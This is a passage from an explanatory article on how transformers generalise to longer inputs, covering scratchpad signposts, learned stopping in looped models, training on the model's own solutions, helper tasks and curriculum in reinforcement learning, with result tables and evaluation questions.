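Both ideas, signposts and recording changes, were tested on 25-million-parameter transformers trained on problems up to length 30 and tested up to length 60. On parity, recording changes without signposts worked well up to length 60, while an ordinary scratchpad failed. Success without signposts is consistent with the theorem because parity is in TC⁰. Signposts greatly improved accuracy on true-or-false formulas. On a task that tracks five objects as they change places, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved the results further.

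These curves show only the three best seeds for each format, out of at least seven. Kraus and colleagues selected them using validation problems that included lengths beyond the training range. The results show that training can produce a solution that generalises, but not how often training does so.

The formats also helped existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. With five worked examples in the prompt, signposts generally improved accuracy on both the formulas and the five-object task, especially on longer problems. A program could similarly number the brackets of a ListOps expression without evaluating it.

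### More steps for longer inputs

A looped model can use more steps on a longer problem without outputting intermediate steps. The bracket-counting transformer runs one loop per level of nesting, and its design determines when it stops. In most looped models, however, the user has to choose the number of loops or train the model to choose it.

Running a model for too many loops can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Training usually checks the answer after a set number of loops, so the model isn't trained to keep it unchanged after that. For example, a model that solves parity by processing one bit per loop might treat the end marker as another bit and change its answer.

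Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, compared ways to choose the number of loops. They trained models on inputs of length less than 20 and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60. One group of models always used 20 loops, and another used *n* loops, where *n* is the input's length. A third trained with a random number of loops within 5 of *n*.

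In the fourth group, the model learned when to stop looping. A small added component gave each loop a probability of being the last. During training, the model stopped at a point sampled from these probabilities, and that point became more likely if the answer's error was lower than usual. During testing, the model stopped at the most probable point.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent at lengths 20 to 60. The figures in brackets show what the models would have scored if someone who knew the answers had picked the best loop for each problem.

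| Task | 20 loops | *n* loops | Random, near *n* | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 17.8 (34.2) | 14.3 (22.1) | 29.6 (30.9) | 39.2 (45.0) |
| Nested brackets | 51.8 (84.6) | 34.2 (66.6) | 85.4 (88.2) | 93.2 (97.5) |
| Removing duplicates | 24.4 (66.1) | 64.5 (78.5) | 68.8 (73.2) | 77.5 (82.8) |
| Copying | 33.0 (62.3) | 43.8 (68.7) | 54.4 (55.9) | 41.3 (43.2) |

With 20 loops, the models often had the right answer at some point but not when they stopped. Random stopping during training nearly closed this gap. It varies the number of loops before the answer is checked, so the model has to be right over a range of loops, which encourages it to keep a correct answer once it reaches one.

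Learned stopping also made training more reliable. Across 32 seeds on binary addition, the standard deviation of the bracketed score was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for models that always used *n* loops. On copying, learned stopping reduced the standard deviation from 13.2 points to 2.7, but the models generalised less well, with the average bracketed score falling from 68.7% to 43.2%.

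The gains in length also varied by task. On nested brackets, accuracy at the best loop was at least 90% at length 60, the longest tested, but on addition it fell below 90% after length 30. If accuracy on addition was at least 90% at lengths 20, 25 and 30, its average over the six longer test lengths was at most 22.5% ((9 × 45 − 3 × 90)/6).

### Why looping eventually stops working

Liang and colleagues examined the internal states of two looped designs in September 2026. In their main task, the model starts from one item and follows a series of relations to reach another, as in "the capital of the country where this person was born". The models trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens, or 11 steps.

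One design keeps the current item in the same place and looks up a new relation at every loop. On inputs of 30 tokens, this stored state had deteriorated so much that the model got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state with the one from a shorter version of the same problem, accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%, so the model could still apply the relations if it started from a good state.

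The other design passes the current item along the sequence from one position to the next, and the timing of each step matters. After extra loops, a program could still read the correct item from the state 97% of the time, but the model could hardly use it, and its average score for the next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the state raised the score to 0.698, which is strong evidence that the extra loops had changed the form of the information without erasing it.

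More loops can give these models time to finish a long problem, but also more chances to introduce errors, from which they rarely recover.

Successful generalisation also doesn't prove that the model follows the intended steps. In another task, each step multiplies a number by an input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by *M*. If *M* is 30 and the next input is 15, the result depends only on whether the current number is odd or even, so the model can discard everything else about it. If *M* is prime, different current numbers always give different results unless the input is a multiple of *M*. The first design generalised for all five composite values of *M* but for only one of the three primes. With *M* = 50, it generalised even though most of its early intermediate results were hard to find in its state. ListOps allows similar shortcuts, since MAX(9, …) is 9 whatever the other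 values are.

### Training on the model's own solutions

Instead of asking a model to make one large jump in difficulty, researchers can ask for many small ones. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, started with a transformer trained on two million correct sums with up to 16 digits, written in reverse order. They then repeated these steps:

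1. Generate 50,000 sums that are one digit longer than before.
2. Let the model answer them.
3. Train the model on its own answers together with all the earlier data.

The model could usually add numbers one digit longer than those it had trained on, so most of the answers it generated for further training were correct. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. On copying and reversing strings, the same method increased the length from 10 symbols to more than 120 in about 100 rounds.

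By the end, the model had trained on sums of almost every length between 16 and 100 digits, though nobody had supplied the answers. This differs from training on 16 digits and testing directly on 100. The researchers also controlled how quickly the problems got harder, and found that a poor schedule could make the whole process fail.

When a model trains on its own answers, the main danger is that it learns from the wrong ones and then makes more. On multiplication and maze-solving, these errors built up and the method failed. It worked again when the researchers filtered the answers by length or by majority vote, neither of which requires knowing the correct answer.

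The filter could be much better for Countdown and Sudoku, because a short program can reject every wrong solution and errors wouldn't build up in the training set. The remaining problem would be getting any correct solutions to the harder puzzles. In Countdown, one more number multiplies the possible calculations by about 30, a much larger jump than one more digit in an addition problem.

### Practising a related task at greater length

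A model may also learn to handle long inputs in one task by training on long inputs in another. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on reverse addition with up to 16 digits and on two related tasks with up to 32. One related task adds each column without carrying, and the other only marks which columns produce a carry. For 58 + 67, the first gives 15 (before reversing the digits) and the second marks both columns.

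Models trained only on addition failed beyond 16 digits. The best models that were also trained on two related helper tasks could add longer numbers, often as long as those in the helper tasks. An unrelated helper task, copying the first number, didn't have this effect, so seeing longer inputs wasn't enough. The two useful tasks cover most of the steps in addition, but the model still had to learn to combine them at lengths where it had never seen the full task.

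The results varied considerably across five seeds, even though all runs used the same data. Transfer worked best when the maximum lengths of the main and helper tasks were within a factor of two of each other. Cai and colleagues suggest that when the lengths differ more, the model learns to associate each task with its own length.

Training on ordinary text may have a similar effect. When Cai and colleagues trained successive checkpoints of a small language model on reverse addition and mazes, later checkpoints generalised to longer problems. The model couldn't do reverse addition before this training, so it hadn't already learned the task from the text. This is another reason results for small transformers trained from scratch may not apply to general-purpose language models.

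### Easy examples in reinforcement learning

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that training a model on the same difficulty it will face in the test can fail when the model is rewarded only for its final answer. Their task has two separate chains of points, and the model has to follow one from a given starting point to its end.

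At first, the model sometimes jumps between distant points. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so it gets the reward half the time whatever it did before. It can therefore learn that moving forward is useful only from attempts without a jump. If the chance of a jump were 10% per step, about 59% of five-step attempts would have no jumps, but only 0.5% of fifty-step attempts would.

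For a simplified one-layer transformer, Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a fixed share of easy examples is enough to prevent this. Training time then grows at most with the square of the chain length, and the model learns a method that works from any starting point. If no examples are shorter than a certain fraction of the full length, the time needed to noticeably change the model grows exponentially. The positive result also assumes that the remaining examples are fairly hard, though experiments suggest this isn't necessary.

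They then trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of arithmetic equations. On problems of complexity 15, it scored 52.9% after training only on that level, 96.2% after training on levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on levels 1 to 10. The last result shows that the model generalised to harder problems, at least beyond the range used for reinforcement learning.

Training on easy examples isn't always enough. Training on only very simple equations failed. In Park and colleagues' Countdown study, the smallest model learned from four-number puzzles but not from three-number puzzles alone. Useful examples are ones that the model can sometimes solve and that require the skill it will need later.

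### Longer reasoning during training

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* that longer reasoning can keep improving a model's accuracy on unfamiliar problems after its accuracy on familiar ones has stopped improving. Researchers often stop increasing reasoning length at that point, which can be too early. The paper's looped transformer repeatedly looks up the last earlier occurrence of a symbol and moves to the position after it. Two loops were enough for almost perfect accuracy on new problems like those in training, but accuracy on a different set kept improving up to about 44 loops.

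The training and test problems were equally hard, each taking four jumps, but the positions visited added up to an even number in training and an odd number in the test. The result therefore concerns unfamiliar combinations and doesn't show that more loops in training help with longer problems.

Repetition could help by ruling out wrong answers that the training examples allow. Suppose the correct rule changes 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0, but training includes only the first two cases. An unrestricted model can give any answer for 2. A model that must apply one rule four times can still give the correct answer, because three applications of the correct rule return each number to itself and the fourth gives the right answer. It can't change 2 to 1, because it would then have to swap 1 and 2, and no rule on these three numbers does that when applied an even number of times. It also can't leave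 2 as 2. In that case 0 and 1 would have different results after four applications but the same result after eight, and with only three numbers, any that merge do so within the first four.

Xue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by reinforcement learning to find the roots of polynomials, with output limits of 128 to 4,096 tokens. Raising the training limit above 256 tokens did not improve accuracy on new polynomials, but accuracy on other arithmetic problems kept rising up to 4,096. This held even when every model could write 4,096 tokens in the test. Models trained with small limits had learned to answer with little reasoning, which worked on polynomials but less well on other arithmetic problems. The test again changed the topic but not the length.

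### Questions to ask about a claimed cure

The table compares how far some of these methods went and what help they had:

| Method and task | Largest size with answers supplied | Result beyond it | Extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad, parity (Zhou and colleagues) | 40 bits | All runs perfect at 50 | A label for each bit |
| Scratchpad, parity (Kraus and colleagues) | 30 bits | Worked well up to 60 | A special scratchpad format |
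| Learned stopping, brackets (Kuo and colleagues) | Length 19 | At least 90% at 60, at the best loop | None in the input |
| Own solutions, addition (Lee and colleagues) | 16 digits | Almost perfect at 100 | Unsolved sums of each length in between |
| Helper tasks, addition (Cai and colleagues) | 16 digits | Often up to about 32 in the best runs | Related tasks up to 32 digits |
| Mixed difficulty, equations (Ran-Milo and colleagues) | Level 10 | 91.6% at level 15 | A general-purpose language model to start from |

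Labels, helper tasks and special architectures can supply part of the task's structure, so the model doesn't have to learn all of it. This help may still be useful, especially if a program can add it without solving the problem, but the result then reflects both the model and the help. Removing one kind of help at a time shows how much the model learned by itself.

**Did every seed succeed?** The success rate should cover all the runs, including those that never learned the training range.

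Testing at 50 bits after training on 40 is an increase of only a quarter, and a method that works at 50 may fail at 80. A good test keeps increasing the difficulty until accuracy falls or the computing budget runs out. When the training range grows during the experiment, as in Lee and colleagues' method, the report should give both the original range and the final one.

Learned stopping helped with nested brackets but not with copying, so a method that works on one task may not work on another. The experiments report no results on ListOps, Countdown or Sudoku for any method in the table. ListOps is the most natural place to try signposts and looping, because its brackets already determine the order of the steps. In Countdown, a model with better bookkeeping would still have to find the right calculation. On Sudoku, tests need to separate any gain from the improvement that comes from repeated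 attempts.
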